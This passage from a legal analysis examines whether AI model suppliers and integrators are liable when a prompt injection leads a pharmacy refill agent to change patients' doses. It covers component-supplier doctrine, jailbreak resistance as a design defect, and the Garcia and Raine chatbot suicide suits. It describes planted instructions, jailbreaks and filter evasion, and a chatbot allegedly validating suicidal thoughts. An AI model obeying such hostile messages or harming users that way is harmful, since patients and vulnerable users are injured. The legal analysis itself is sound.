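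The Supreme Court of California held that the jury's verdict should stand. It explained that a supplier can satisfy its duty to warn end users if it adequately warns its immediate buyer, or if it knows that the buyer is aware or should be aware of the specific danger. In either case, the supplier must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to warn those users. Whether that reliance is reasonable depends on how grave the risk is, how likely the buyer is to warn users, and whether the supplier could feasibly reach them itself. The supplier must prove that it met these conditions.

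Special Electric had not. Johns-Manville knew that asbestos was dangerous, but no evidence established that it knew how much worse crocidolite was. The jury had also heard that one of Special Electric's salespeople told customers crocidolite was safer than other kinds of asbestos. Two of the seven justices wanted a stricter rule, under which a supplier that gives no warning must know that its buyer is actually aware of the danger. They pointed out that warning a direct buyer costs very little.

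The pharmacy chain is in a similar position to Johns-Manville. It is an expert on medicines but may know little about prompt injection, so a court could easily find that it was not sophisticated about that danger. A warning in the supplier's terms that the model makes mistakes would probably not be specific enough. The supplier would be much safer if it had told the chain that outsiders can plant instructions in a message and that a person should approve every change of dose. If its sales staff had also described the model as safe for unsupervised medical work, that would damage the defense, as the crocidolite salesperson did.

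The comparison is weaker for end users. Webb could have worn a respirator if anyone had warned him. A patient who reads that AI models can be manipulated can do little except refuse the agent or check every refill. To be useful, a warning has to reach the company that sets the agent's permissions, and that company may still ignore it.

### The integrator as maker of the finished product

The court in *O'Neil* restated the rule that the maker of a finished product is strictly liable for injuries from its defects, including those that come from another company's component. If a defective model makes the refill agent defective, the patients can recover from the chain without proving that it chose the model carelessly. They can also sue without first finding out which company's engineers made the mistake.

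A practical reason for this is that a manufacturer that buys parts can demand safer ones and negotiate over who pays for accidents, while a patient has no dealings with the model supplier. A small integrator may have little bargaining power with a large AI company, but it has more than its patients do.

The chain's best reply is that it sells medicine and the service of dispensing it, not the agent, which is one of its tools. California's supreme court accepted a somewhat similar argument from a hotel whose guest had fallen in an allegedly defective bathtub, reasoning that providing the bathtub for guests to use did not make the hotel a retailer of bathtubs. The chain is a less sympathetic defendant because it built the agent itself and offered it to patients under its own brand. Still, courts have generally not applied strict liability to professional services such as medicine, and some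 judges may see automated refills as pharmacy work done by software.

If the chain won that point, the patients would have to prove negligence. That should not be especially hard, because the chain let a model override dose limits with no pharmacist involved and would have to explain why.

### The component claim against Google

*Garcia* is the closest American decision on whether an AI company can be liable as a component supplier, though it does not involve an attacker. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character A.I., an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. According to the complaint by his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted to the app and killed himself in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the characters. She sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, its two founders, and Google.

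The claim against Google rested on its unusually close history with Character Technologies. The company's founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google refused to release to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 and started Character Technologies. Google later provided the company with cloud computing, including specialized chips. In August 2024, it rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal that also gave it a license to their technology. Garcia alleged that the model behind the app "was invented and initially built at Google".

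Google asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that Garcia had identified no proprietary Google part in the app and no substantial participation in integrating one. The court agreed that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing. The court held that she had adequately alleged both a component and substantial participation, because a court must assume at this stage that the plaintiff's facts are true. The alleged defect was the model's humanlike manner, which led the boy to read too much into its words.

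The court's treatment of computing is open to doubt. Google's chips and cloud services made the app possible, but supplying them does not mean Google helped decide how the app would use a model. Under the drafters' comments, technical services alone are not substantial participation. If they were, a supplier that hosts its own model would be participating in every product its customers build, and the doctrine would protect almost no one in the industry. The decision is easier to defend if it is read as resting on all of Garcia's allegations about the two companies taken together, and the court did refer to Google's "considerable level of involvement".

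The court also allowed her claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies to proceed. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance, so carelessness is not enough. She relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its models. The court distinguished a U.S. Supreme Court case about Twitter, whose services were open to everyone, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies. An ordinary model supplier would have a stronger defense, since it usually offers the same interface to any business that signs up.

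Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Google's denial that it created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it." Garcia's lawyer called the component ruling historic. In July 2025, according to McWaters and Stubblefield, the court refused to certify an early appeal. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether Google had supplied a component, and no appeals court reviewed the theory. Other plaintiffs can cite the decision, but it reflects only one trial judge's view of unproven facts.

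### A raw material that the supplier keeps running

Suppliers of foundation models can compare them to raw materials, which have many uses and which buyers turn into products. The comparison appeals to suppliers because the law is lenient toward sellers of raw materials. According to the comments to § 5, sand or gravel can be contaminated but "cannot be defectively designed". A manufacturer that puts such a material to an improper use is responsible for that decision.

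In *Webb*, the California court set out four conditions from an earlier case, in which women with breast implants had sued a company that supplied the silicone. The supplier owed them no duty because the material was not inherently dangerous, the supplier sold it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, the buyer changed it substantially, and the supplier had a limited role in making the finished implant.

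The supplier of a hosted model would have trouble meeting these conditions. People disagree about whether such a model is inherently dangerous, and while some integrators are sophisticated, others are individuals working alone. More importantly, an integrator that writes a system prompt and connects a database has not altered the model, which remains on the supplier's computers and is the same for other customers. The supplier's role is also not very limited, because it processes every message the agent receives. Downloadable weights that an integrator has retrained and runs itself are much closer to silicone.

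Unlike gravel, a model is also designed. The supplier chose how to train it and which requests it should refuse, so a court can ask whether the design was reasonable. Struckman and Silbey (2025) add that AI supply chains differ from traditional ones partly because each step contributes data and layers of inference. This may make it hard to tell where the component ends and the finished product begins. If the refill agent produces a wrong dose, the cause may lie in how the supplier's training interacted with the deployer's instructions.

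The supplier's continuing control matters most. Crane could do nothing in 1965 about a valve it had delivered during the Second World War, but a model supplier can improve its model while the chain is using it, and may see somebody attacking other customers in the same way. Sharkey points out that the Restatement already includes a duty to warn after a sale, for sellers who know or should know of a substantial risk. A supplier that hosts its model can usually warn its direct customers within minutes.

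Unlike a car part, a model can also be updated by its supplier after the buyer has tested it. A pharmacy chain may test its agent carefully in March, and the supplier may then change the model in April. If the new version is easier to manipulate, the chain has had no chance to inspect the part that failed. The reasons for protecting component sellers are weak here, because the supplier doesn't need to understand pharmacy to test its own update or tell customers about it.

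The supplier still needs that protection for decisions that depend on facts only the chain knows, such as the right dose for a patient. A court could sensibly treat the supplier as a component seller when the complaint concerns the agent's permissions, and as a service operator when the complaint is that the supplier ignored an attack or released a bad update. No court in the cases described here has made that distinction.

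Botero Arcila's article *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) uses the law on components and raw materials to suggest what courts should consider instead of relying on labels. She proposes five factors, which would apply to the pharmacy case roughly like this:

| Factor | Model supplier | Pharmacy chain |
|---|---|---|
| Relative expertise | Knows how models fail | Knows which doses are safe |
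| Stage at which precautions are most efficient | Training and filters can protect every customer | A limit on permissions can stop this harm before launch |
| Context of deployment | Offers the model for general use | Chose a medical use that can injure people |
| Foreseeability of specific uses and risks | Could expect manipulation, but may not have known about the doses | Knew what the agent could do |
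| Participation in the harmful outcome | Ran the model that followed the message | Let the agent override the dose limits |

The factors point to the right facts but have no fixed weights. A judge could hold the supplier liable by giving most weight to expertise in models, or the chain by giving most weight to the medical setting. The factors are also a scholar's proposal, so no court has to follow them. In her report for Mozilla, Botero Arcila argues that companies along the supply chain should by default share responsibility when a plaintiff can show fault, and that plaintiffs should get easier access to evidence and help with the burden of proof. She would keep stricter liability for some cases.

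### The pharmacy case under § 5

In the first case, the chain has only hosted access. It opens an account, reads the documentation and builds the agent with its own staff. The supplier's engineers do not know about the project.

The supplier did not substantially participate in the integration, so § 5(b) does not apply. General documentation is technical advice, and even if a sales manager knew about the refill agent, the furnace case suggests knowing about it would not count as participation. The patients could cite the cloud-computing part of *Garcia*, since this agent wouldn't work without the supplier's computers either. The supplier would answer that it gave the chain the same interface as everyone else.

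The patients are left with § 5(a), which requires them to prove that the model itself was defective and that the defect caused the wrong doses. If they succeed, the supplier is liable even though the chain's design was also bad. They may also argue that the supplier did not adequately warn the chain about hostile messages. If the model was not defective and the warnings were adequate, the supplier should win on product liability. The patients would then have to recover their $10 million from the chain, unless they could show that the supplier was negligent in running the model.

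Now suppose the chain pays the supplier for help. The supplier's engineers spend two months on the project, choose the model, write most of the system prompt and connect the agent to the prescription records. They and the chain's staff agree to let the agent override the dose limits without a pharmacist.

This is substantial participation on almost any reading of the comments, because the engineers helped to choose the component and design the product around it. If the missing approval step made the agent defective and led to the injuries, the supplier is liable under § 5(b) even if its model was as hard to manipulate as any on the market. The supplier can't claim that it had no responsibility for the chain's design. Arguing that the engineers overlooked the danger, as the designer of the factory bin did, wouldn't help it much either.

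Many real projects would fall between these versions. An engineer who spends an hour explaining how to write a prompt has probably only given advice. One who reviews and approves the whole design has done more, though the comments do not settle how much is enough. The patients' lawyers would ask for the contract, the design documents and the messages between the two teams. A message showing that the supplier's engineer objected to the override would help the supplier and badly hurt the chain. It might not be a complete defense, because § 5(b) bases liability on participation in the integration and does not expressly require the seller to have chosen the defective feature.

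The rule also gives a cautious supplier a reason to stay out of its customers' projects, even when its engineers would have noticed the missing check. A supplier might reasonably take part anyway, since a safer agent means fewer injuries that could lead to lawsuits.

Section 5 is less useful in the theft variant because it covers harm to people and property, and a customer whose money the agent has given away may have suffered only economic loss. In the stranger variant, the supplier cannot argue that it supplied only a component, because the general assistant is the supplier's own finished product.

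## Whether a model that can be jailbroken is defective

If the pharmacy chain has only hosted access, the patients' product claim against the supplier depends on proving that the model was defective. Courts decide this by comparing the product with a safer design the maker could have used, or with what an ordinary user would have expected. A successful attack doesn't prove a defect on its own, since the UK government's testers broke every system they examined.

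### The risk-utility test

To prove a design defect under § 2(b) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, the plaintiff must identify a reasonable alternative design. According to the drafters' comments, a court may consider how likely and serious the harm was, what consumers expect, what warnings came with the product, and how the alternative would have affected the product's cost and usefulness. The plaintiff need not build a prototype, but she will usually need an expert to testify that the alternative was feasible.

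An alternative design that would have prevented the plaintiff's injury is still inadequate if it creates other dangers that are just as great. In medicine, for example, a filter that blocks hostile messages might also block a diabetic's insulin refill.

Sharkey reports that courts have not widely adopted the strict requirement of an alternative design, although most use some form of risk-utility test for designs. California's version is more favorable to plaintiffs. Under Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), a plaintiff who shows that the design caused her injury can shift to the company the burden of proving that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Since a model supplier holds nearly all the evidence about its model, who bears this burden could decide the case.

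It also helps a claimant to identify a specific flaw. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes a trend in which courts examine particular features of software, such as its warnings, defaults and safeguards, without first settling whether software in general is a product. A claim that the supplier did not screen incoming messages for planted instructions, when two of its competitors did, is much easier to compare with an alternative than a claim that the model is too easy to manipulate. Chambers adds that a defendant may have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments before winning on the law, which gives a supplier some reason to settle even a doubtful claim.

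### A filter that costs $4 million

Suppose a stronger filter would cost the supplier $4 million a year and cut the expected harm from misuse of its model from $9 million to $3 million. The filter would prevent $6 million of expected harm for $4 million, so leaving it out looks like a design defect.

If the filter also blocks legitimate uses worth $3 million a year to customers, its full cost is $7 million. That is more than the $6 million of harm it prevents, so the supplier was right to leave it out. The filter costs more than it saves whenever the blocked uses are worth more than $2 million a year.

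The supplier could still lose, because the patients can propose another alternative, such as a filter that runs only on agents that can change medical records. Suppose this filter costs $1 million, blocks legitimate uses worth $500,000, and prevents $3.5 million of harm.

| Alternative design | Cost to supplier | Legitimate uses lost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger filter that blocks only attacks | $4 million | none | $6 million | $2 million |
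| Stronger filter that also blocks legitimate uses | $4 million | $3 million | $6 million | −$1 million |
| Filter for medical agents only | $1 million | $0.5 million | $3.5 million | $2 million |

All these figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to establish. The harm prevented is especially uncertain because attackers adapt. If they found other ways to cause half of the $6 million in harm, the first filter would prevent only $3 million and would no longer be worth its cost. A supplier's expert would surely make this argument, and the patients' expert would reply that many attackers give up when an attack becomes more expensive.

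The expected harm also depends on the permissions integrators give their agents. If every integrator limited those permissions sensibly, a hostile message would do less damage and the supplier's filter would be worth less. But the supplier can't assume they will, because careless integrators are foreseeable too. A fair estimate would use the permissions integrators actually grant, which the supplier may be able to learn from its own traffic.

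### What an ordinary user would expect

Some states keep the older consumer-expectations test from § 402A of the 1965 Restatement, either alone or alongside risk-utility. The test's ordinary consumer has the knowledge common in the community. In California, a plaintiff can rely on the test only where everyday experience lets jurors judge how safely the product should have performed. The state's supreme court imposed that limit in Soule v. General Motors (1994), a case about how a car's wheel and floor behaved in a collision. Jurors have no everyday sense of how a car should crumple at a particular speed and angle.

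A supplier could reasonably say the same about a model's resistance to attack, since few people have a settled idea of how many hours an expert should need to break a safeguard. But a patient may simply expect a refill agent not to change a dose because an outsider told it to, and jurors can judge that expectation without an engineer's help.

People may come to expect less of models as they hear about more attacks, and a supplier whose model was notoriously easy to jailbreak could then argue under this test that nobody was surprised. Courts can avoid some of this problem by looking at what users of the finished product expected. Patients may know nothing of the model's reputation, though the chain's engineers should.

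### Products that people abuse on purpose

Courts have long dealt with deliberate or foolish abuse of products. They have reached different results, partly because of the choice between these two tests.

In Griggs v. BIC Corp. (1992), a three-year-old with a disposable lighter started a fire that injured a baby. A federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law rejected the strict liability claim because children were not the lighter's intended users. It allowed the negligence claim to continue because the maker could foresee that children would play with lighters and might have had a duty to make its lighters childproof.

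In Calles v. Scripto-Tokai Corp. (2007), the Supreme Court of Illinois considered a fatal fire that a three-year-old had started with a utility lighter. The claim failed the consumer-expectations test because consumers expect a lighter to produce a flame, but the court held that a jury could still find the design defective by weighing its risks against its benefits. A claim over a jailbroken assistant might instead pass the consumer-expectations test and fail the risk-benefit test, if the assistant's answer shocked jurors but no filter could have stopped it at an acceptable cost.

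Since 1994, federal childproofing rules have required that at least 85% of the children in a test group fail to operate a disposable lighter. A lighter can comply even if some children manage to light it. Nobody has set an equivalent figure for jailbreaks, so juries would have to decide how much resistance is enough.

In the medicine cases, a criminal tampered with the product. After seven people in the Chicago area died from poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982, federal regulators required tamper-resistant packaging for many nonprescription drugs. In Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson (1988), a woman had died after someone put cyanide in a capsule, even though the package had a glued box, a plastic seal around the cap and a foil seal over the bottle's mouth. A federal court in New York ruled for the maker and accepted that no packaging could keep out every determined tamperer.

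Johnson & Johnson also changed the product itself. Soon after the woman's death in 1986, it stopped selling the capsules over the counter and offered solid caplets, which are harder to poison unnoticed. The caplet is a better comparison for the pharmacy case than the packaging, because a supplier may be unable to stop every hostile message, but the chain can build its agent so that such a message has very little effect.

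The lawsuits over hackable cars, which seem to be the closest precedent, are of little use because neither appeals court decided whether the cars were defective. In 2015, researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a highway, and its maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Jeep owners sued because their vehicles were vulnerable, as did owners of Toyota, Ford and General Motors cars in a separate case. Federal appeals courts ruled against the Jeep owners in 2022 and the other owners in 2017 because they had not shown an injury that would let them sue in federal court. The patients in the pharmacy case would not face this obstacle, since they took the wrong doses.

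Resistance to abuse seems most clearly part of the design duty when the abuse is common and a cheap, known feature would stop much of it, especially if victims cannot protect themselves. The duty is weaker when the maker has added the usual protections and a skilled criminal defeats them. On that reasoning, the models that FAR.AI's researchers broke for less than $300 resemble lighters without a child lock, because other developers already used a known defense against each weakness. The two models for which the researchers found no universal jailbreak are more like the sealed capsules.

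### Warnings to integrators and duties after launch

Section 2(c) makes a missing warning a defect in its own right, but the drafters' comments reject using a warning in place of a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted. Although a warning is usually cheaper than a filter, the supplier should have built the filter for medical agents if it was worth its cost, even if the documentation warned about hostile messages.

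Warnings are most useful for risks that remain after reasonable design. For example, if the supplier knows that a safeguard works poorly in some languages or with long documents, it should warn the chain, which can then test for the problem or keep such documents away from the agent.

In the stranger variant, a warning does almost no good because the only person who reads it is the attacker, who wants the harm to happen. OpenAI made a related argument when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argued that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack.

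The duty to warn can continue after a sale. Under § 10, a seller must warn later if a reasonable person in its position would do so, which depends on four conditions:

1. The seller is aware of a substantial danger to people or property, or ought to be.
2. It can identify the people to warn, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
3. It can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning.
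4. The risk is great enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

A supplier that hosts its model can easily meet these conditions, because it has its customers' addresses and those customers can change an agent's permissions the same day. A supplier of downloadable weights may not know who has them. Sharkey makes the general point that developers cannot test a model before launch, document the work and then ignore serious risks that appear in use.

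The Restatement is more lenient about repairs. Under § 11, a seller generally has no duty to recall a product unless the government orders a recall or the seller starts one and does it carelessly. That rule suits a maker whose products are scattered across the country, but it fits a hosted model badly because the supplier provides the model afresh every day. The patients could argue that each day's service is a new distribution, and that the court should judge the model by the safeguards available on the day of the attack.

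### Misuse and later modification

Misuse does not automatically defeat a defect claim, though companies often raise it as a defense. The drafters' comments to § 2 treat foreseeable misuse as a risk that a reasonable design should address, although some conduct is so unusual and so costly to prevent that a maker need not plan for it. In California, misuse is a complete defense only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. A supplier that trains its model to resist jailbreaks will have difficulty arguing that a jailbreak was unforeseeable.

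Modification raises a different problem because the product that caused the harm may no longer be the one the supplier designed. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and a young worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the maker was not liable for the design, despite evidence that it knew about such alterations, because the employer had substantially changed a machine that was safe when it left the factory.

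The same court later softened the effect of that rule. It allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard to continue because there was evidence that the maker purposely built the machine to work without the guard. In Liriano v. Hobart (1998), a grocery store had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and the court held that the maker might still have had a duty to warn against using the grinder without it.

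An integrator that removes a model's safeguards by fine-tuning is much like the employer with the molding machine. If the chain trained the model on its own records and made it more likely to follow hostile messages, the supplier could argue that the chain had changed the product. The patients would reply that the supplier sold fine-tuning as a service, knew that it could weaken safeguards, and should have warned the chain or tested the result. The forklift case supports that reply, but less strongly if the chain deliberately evaded the supplier's checks.

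A user who downloads a model's weights can remove the safeguards on their own computer. This is foreseeable, so a court could ask whether the supplier could have released the model more safely, such as by leaving dangerous material out of its training. In a state that follows Robinson, however, the supplier would probably defeat a design claim if the weights had reasonable safeguards at release.

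### The misuse defense in Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI has already pleaded misuse in a suit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to his parents' lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), the complaint alleges that the model made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The parents' *First Amended Complaint* claims defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the strict liability claim as resting on what an ordinary customer would expect.

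In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI attributed any harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (Futurism). It also argued that he broke the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around safety filters (The Decoder, *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*). OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used the product, and that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Insurance Journal, 2025).

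The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act."

The hundred referrals could help either side. They are evidence that the safeguards worked repeatedly. They also suggest that OpenAI had foreseen such conversations, which weakens the claim that the use was unforeseeable, and a jury may wonder why the product continued the conversations after so many warnings. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the parents allege that it failed to disengage. The terms of use are a weaker argument for OpenAI. They may show that it forbade the conduct, but forbidding a misuse doesn't make it unforeseeable.

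No court has decided these questions in the case. In February, the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) joined the suit with 11 others. OpenAI supported joining them, and Adam's father objected. The judge paused all 12 until a trial judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Judge Ethan Schulman was still appointing the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side.

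Raine applies imperfectly to adversarial misuse because the person who allegedly got around the safeguards was also the person who died. In the pharmacy case, the patients misused nothing, so a supplier can't blame them for an outsider's breach of its terms.

### When a failed safeguard counts as a malfunction

A plaintiff doesn't always have to prove a specific defect. Section 3 allows a jury to infer that a product was defective if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and did not result solely from causes other than a defect. If a new car's brakes fail on the drive home from the dealer, the buyer doesn't have to identify the broken part. A successful jailbreak fits this rule less well, because attackers also jailbreak carefully designed models and the supplier will say that the attacker was the sole cause.

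A broad malfunction rule could also penalize companies for adding safeguards. Companies are strictly liable for manufacturing defects, which are departures from a product's intended design. An airbag's design specifies the physical conditions that should trigger it, so an airbag can meet its specification and still fail to save somebody. The intended design of a safety filter may be no more precise than "block harmful content." Every harmful output that gets through would then be a departure from that design, however good the filter is, but the same output from a model with no filter would not be.

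Holding suppliers liable for every attack their filters miss could discourage them from using filters. In the earlier example, assuming the $4 million filter blocked no legitimate uses, a supplier that installed it would pay $7 million, including $3 million for the remaining harm. Without the filter, the supplier would face up to $9 million in design claims but would pay only those the victims won. If they recovered less than about 78% of that sum, the supplier would save money by leaving the filter out. One answer is to define a malfunction by what users could reasonably expect after an adequate warning, since people who know that a filter misses some attacks do not expect it to catch every one.

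Ramakrishnan proposes a more limited rule within negligence. A plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the question of breach to a jury without an expert or other evidence of what the developer did wrong. The jury could find for her but would not have to, and the developer could still prove that it had been careful. He offers two definitions of such a flaw, which courts could use separately or together. One covers behavior that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person had done it, and the other covers behavior that violates a clear safety expectation of the model's user or a third party.

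His main reason is that plaintiffs may be unable to find experts. Much of the relevant expertise is inside the AI companies, and many outside specialists used to work for them, may still own their shares, or need their cooperation to access models. This is a fair concern, but under the rule a careful developer might have to go through a trial to show that a shocking output was not its fault.

The rule is also harder to apply when an attacker is involved. Ramakrishnan's clearest examples are models that encourage a user to kill himself or confirm a user's murderous delusions. A human assistant fooled by a forged message into changing a dose would not have committed an intentional tort, so the first definition doesn't fit the pharmacy case well. The second fits better, because patients expect that an outsider cannot rewrite their prescriptions.

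### The tests applied to the model and the agent

The patients' best claim against the supplier is still that its model lacked a particular defense that competitors used and that would probably have stopped the hostile message. To win on design, they would also have to show that this defense would not have blocked too many legitimate requests. If the model already had the usual defenses, the patients would probably lose on design. They might still win on warnings if the supplier knew that planted instructions could control an agent, or saw the same attack elsewhere, and did not tell the chain.

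The chain's agent is much easier to criticize. The alternative design is a dose limit that the model cannot override. If an attack causing $10 million in harm has a 3% chance of happening each year, a limit that always stopped it would be worth up to $300,000 a year, and it should cost far less. Patients would lose little, because the agent's job is to refill prescriptions and a pharmacist can handle the occasional change of dose. Patients would also have a strong argument under the consumer-expectations test. A warning on the refill screen would not make the design acceptable, because patients can't see the attack and have no practical way to check every dose.

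If the chain persuaded the court that its agent is a service, the same missing dose limit would be the main evidence that the chain was negligent. Proving that the supplier's model was defective would not remove the chain's liability either, because both products can be defective at once, and a defective component may be what makes the finished agent unsafe.

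## Whether the attacker's wrongdoing frees the companies from negligence liability

The chain left out a cheap dose limit, and the supplier may have left out a defense that its competitors used. Each can still answer that an outsider chose to commit the crime that hurt the patients. A company may argue that the crime was a superseding cause, meaning a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Or it may argue that it had no duty to protect the patients from criminals, in which case its carelessness doesn't matter. The duty argument is the bigger threat to the patients' claims, particularly the one against the supplier.

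### When a crime breaks the chain of causation

Judges once tended to hold only the last wrongdoer before an injury liable. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) illustrates the old rule with a train engineer who neglects to sound his horn. A careless driver then bumps a stopped car onto the tracks, and the train hits it. Even if an earlier blast of the horn would have saved the man inside, his family could recover nothing for the engineer's mistake, because the driver's carelessness came later.

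The American Law Institute abandoned that rule in the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm, a separate work from the Restatement on products. Three of its sections matter here:

- Under § 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with someone else's misconduct or permits it.
- Under § 29, a careless defendant pays only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless.
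- Under § 34, the same limit applies when another person's independent act also caused the harm.

A dose limit that the model can't override is worth having largely because somebody may manipulate the model. If the chain leaves the limit out and somebody does, patients suffer the harm the limit was meant to prevent, so the attacker's crime is no reason to excuse the chain. Section 449 of the Restatement (Second) contains much the same rule and expressly includes criminal acts.

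Some crimes would still fall outside the risk. Suppose the hostile message tripled a patient's order of pills, and a thief who noticed the large parcel attacked her on her doorstep and broke her arm. A dose limit would have prevented the attack, but dose limits are meant to prevent overdoses, so the chain would probably not be liable for her injury.

The wickedness of a later act does not in itself free the earlier wrongdoer from liability. In another of Goldberg and Zipursky's examples, a badly made car stalls on railroad tracks, and the train's engineer, who has plenty of time to stop, deliberately hits it. The carmaker escapes liability under § 34 because the engineer's act is as unexpected as a sinkhole opening under the car. An attack on an AI agent is not unexpected in that way, because so many warnings have been published.

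Foreseeability is nevertheless a "somewhat nebulous and pliable concept," as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung warn in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024). A court may call an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay seems unfair, and judges uneasy about suits against AI companies could do the same.

### Why a court may still find no duty

Under § 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. Under § 37, someone whose conduct has not created such a risk owes no duty of care unless an exception applies. One exception, in § 40, covers special relationships, such as those between a hotel and its guests or a school and its students. A passerby may therefore watch a burglary and do nothing, but a hotel must take reasonable steps to keep burglars out of its guests' rooms.

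Judges decide whether a duty exists, so a company that wins on duty can end the case before trial. Juries usually decide whether a crime fell within the risk.

The Restatement is cautious about extending this liability to ordinary commerce. Comment h to § 19, which Ramakrishnan quotes at length, notes that a retailer can foresee that some buyers of cars will drive irresponsibly and that some buyers of guns will misuse them. It says that sending every such claim to a jury would be "troublesome" and that judges should consider the policy consequences first. Courts have held, for example, that a car dealer need not find out whether a customer has a valid driver's license. A model supplier would argue that renting out a general-purpose model is also ordinary commerce. The patients would reply that a model supplier, unlike a car dealer, can monitor how customers use its product and cut off their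 access.

Goldberg and Zipursky think the drafters described the law they wanted rather than the law courts apply. On their reading, §§ 19, 34 and 37 together would expose anyone who carelessly makes another person's wrong more likely to liability for it. A man who cosigns a car loan for a friend with road rage could face a claim from someone the friend runs into. A fertilizer maker could face claims from the victims if terrorists turn its product into a bomb. Courts have rejected claims like these. In 1999 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against a fertilizer maker by the owner of the World Trade Center over the 1993 bombing, on grounds of both duty and proximate cause.

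These examples are slightly less alarming than they look, because even under the Restatement the cosigner and the fertilizer maker would be liable only if a jury also found them careless. But the examples do show that many judges would rather not let a jury decide.

States also differ on duty. Steenson (2023) finds that some courts have removed foreseeability from the question of duty, as the Third Restatement recommends, while others still consider it there and some have rejected the new approach outright. Virginia is among the stricter states. In *Kuhn v. Giampa*, a Fairfax County trial court applied the rule that a negligence claim based on a third person's crime requires a special relationship or a duty the defendant assumed. Claims over the same attack could therefore reach a jury in one state and be rejected by a judge in another.

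### The pharmacy chain's duty to its patients

The chain will have trouble persuading any court that it owed no duty. Its own agent changed the doses, so the chain's conduct created the risk, and § 7 applies even without a special relationship. Even states that excuse pharmacists from warning about a drug's side effects generally expect them to fill the prescription correctly.

A judge might nevertheless see the case as a failure to protect patients from an outsider. The patients could then rely on § 40, whose list of special relationships includes that between a business open to the public and the people on its premises. Patients using a refill agent are not on the pharmacy's premises, but the list is not exhaustive. A court could extend it to pharmacies and their patients, since a patient depends on her pharmacy at least as much as a shopper depends on a store.

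CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)*, a casebook chapter, reprints the New Hampshire opinion in Walls v. Oxford Management (1993), where an attacker had sexually assaulted a woman in the parking lot of her apartment complex. The court declined to make landlords generally responsible for crime, but it recognized a duty where a landlord has undertaken to provide security or is responsible for a known defect that foreseeably increases the danger. An agent's unchecked power over doses resembles such a defect, at least once the chain has been warned about it. If the chain also advertised that it checks every refill for safety, the patients could argue that it had undertaken to protect them.

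### The supplier's duty to people it has never dealt with

The supplier has no relationship with the patients and may not know that the refill agent exists. It would probably cite Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp. (2001), in which relatives of people killed with handguns accused the gun makers of careless marketing and distribution. New York's highest court found that the makers owed the relatives no duty of care, because there were so many possible plaintiffs, the makers were several steps removed from the shooters, and the relatives had not shown that more careful distribution would have kept the guns from those particular criminals.

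That reasoning applies only partly to a hosted model. The supplier's computers processed the hostile message and produced the instruction to change the dose, whereas Beretta had no further contact with its guns after selling them. The supplier also trained its model partly to recognize and refuse hostile instructions, while a gun works equally well for every owner. If competitors' models would have ignored this message, the patients can show how more care would have protected them, which the relatives in Hamilton could not do.

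In California, where several large AI companies have their headquarters, liability may depend on whether a company created a risk or only failed to prevent one. In Brown v. USA Taekwondo (2021), athletes sued sports organizations over sexual abuse by their coach. The state's supreme court explained that a defendant that did not contribute to the danger has a duty to protect others only if a special relationship exists, and that courts may still limit that duty for policy reasons.

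The patients would therefore describe the supplier's fault as an action, running a model that strangers could easily take over, while the supplier would describe it as a failure to stop an outsider. The patients' description is more accurate because the model carried out the harmful step, but it is less persuasive if their only complaint is that the supplier did not monitor the chain's traffic closely enough.

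The supplier's position is even weaker in one respect in the stranger variant, because the supplier deals directly with the attacker and may be able to read his requests. But a person commits the final act rather than the model, which makes the case more like the gun cases. Van der Merwe and his coauthors expect states to diverge over AI misuse much as they have over gun makers' liability for mass shootings.

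### Neither strict liability nor immunity

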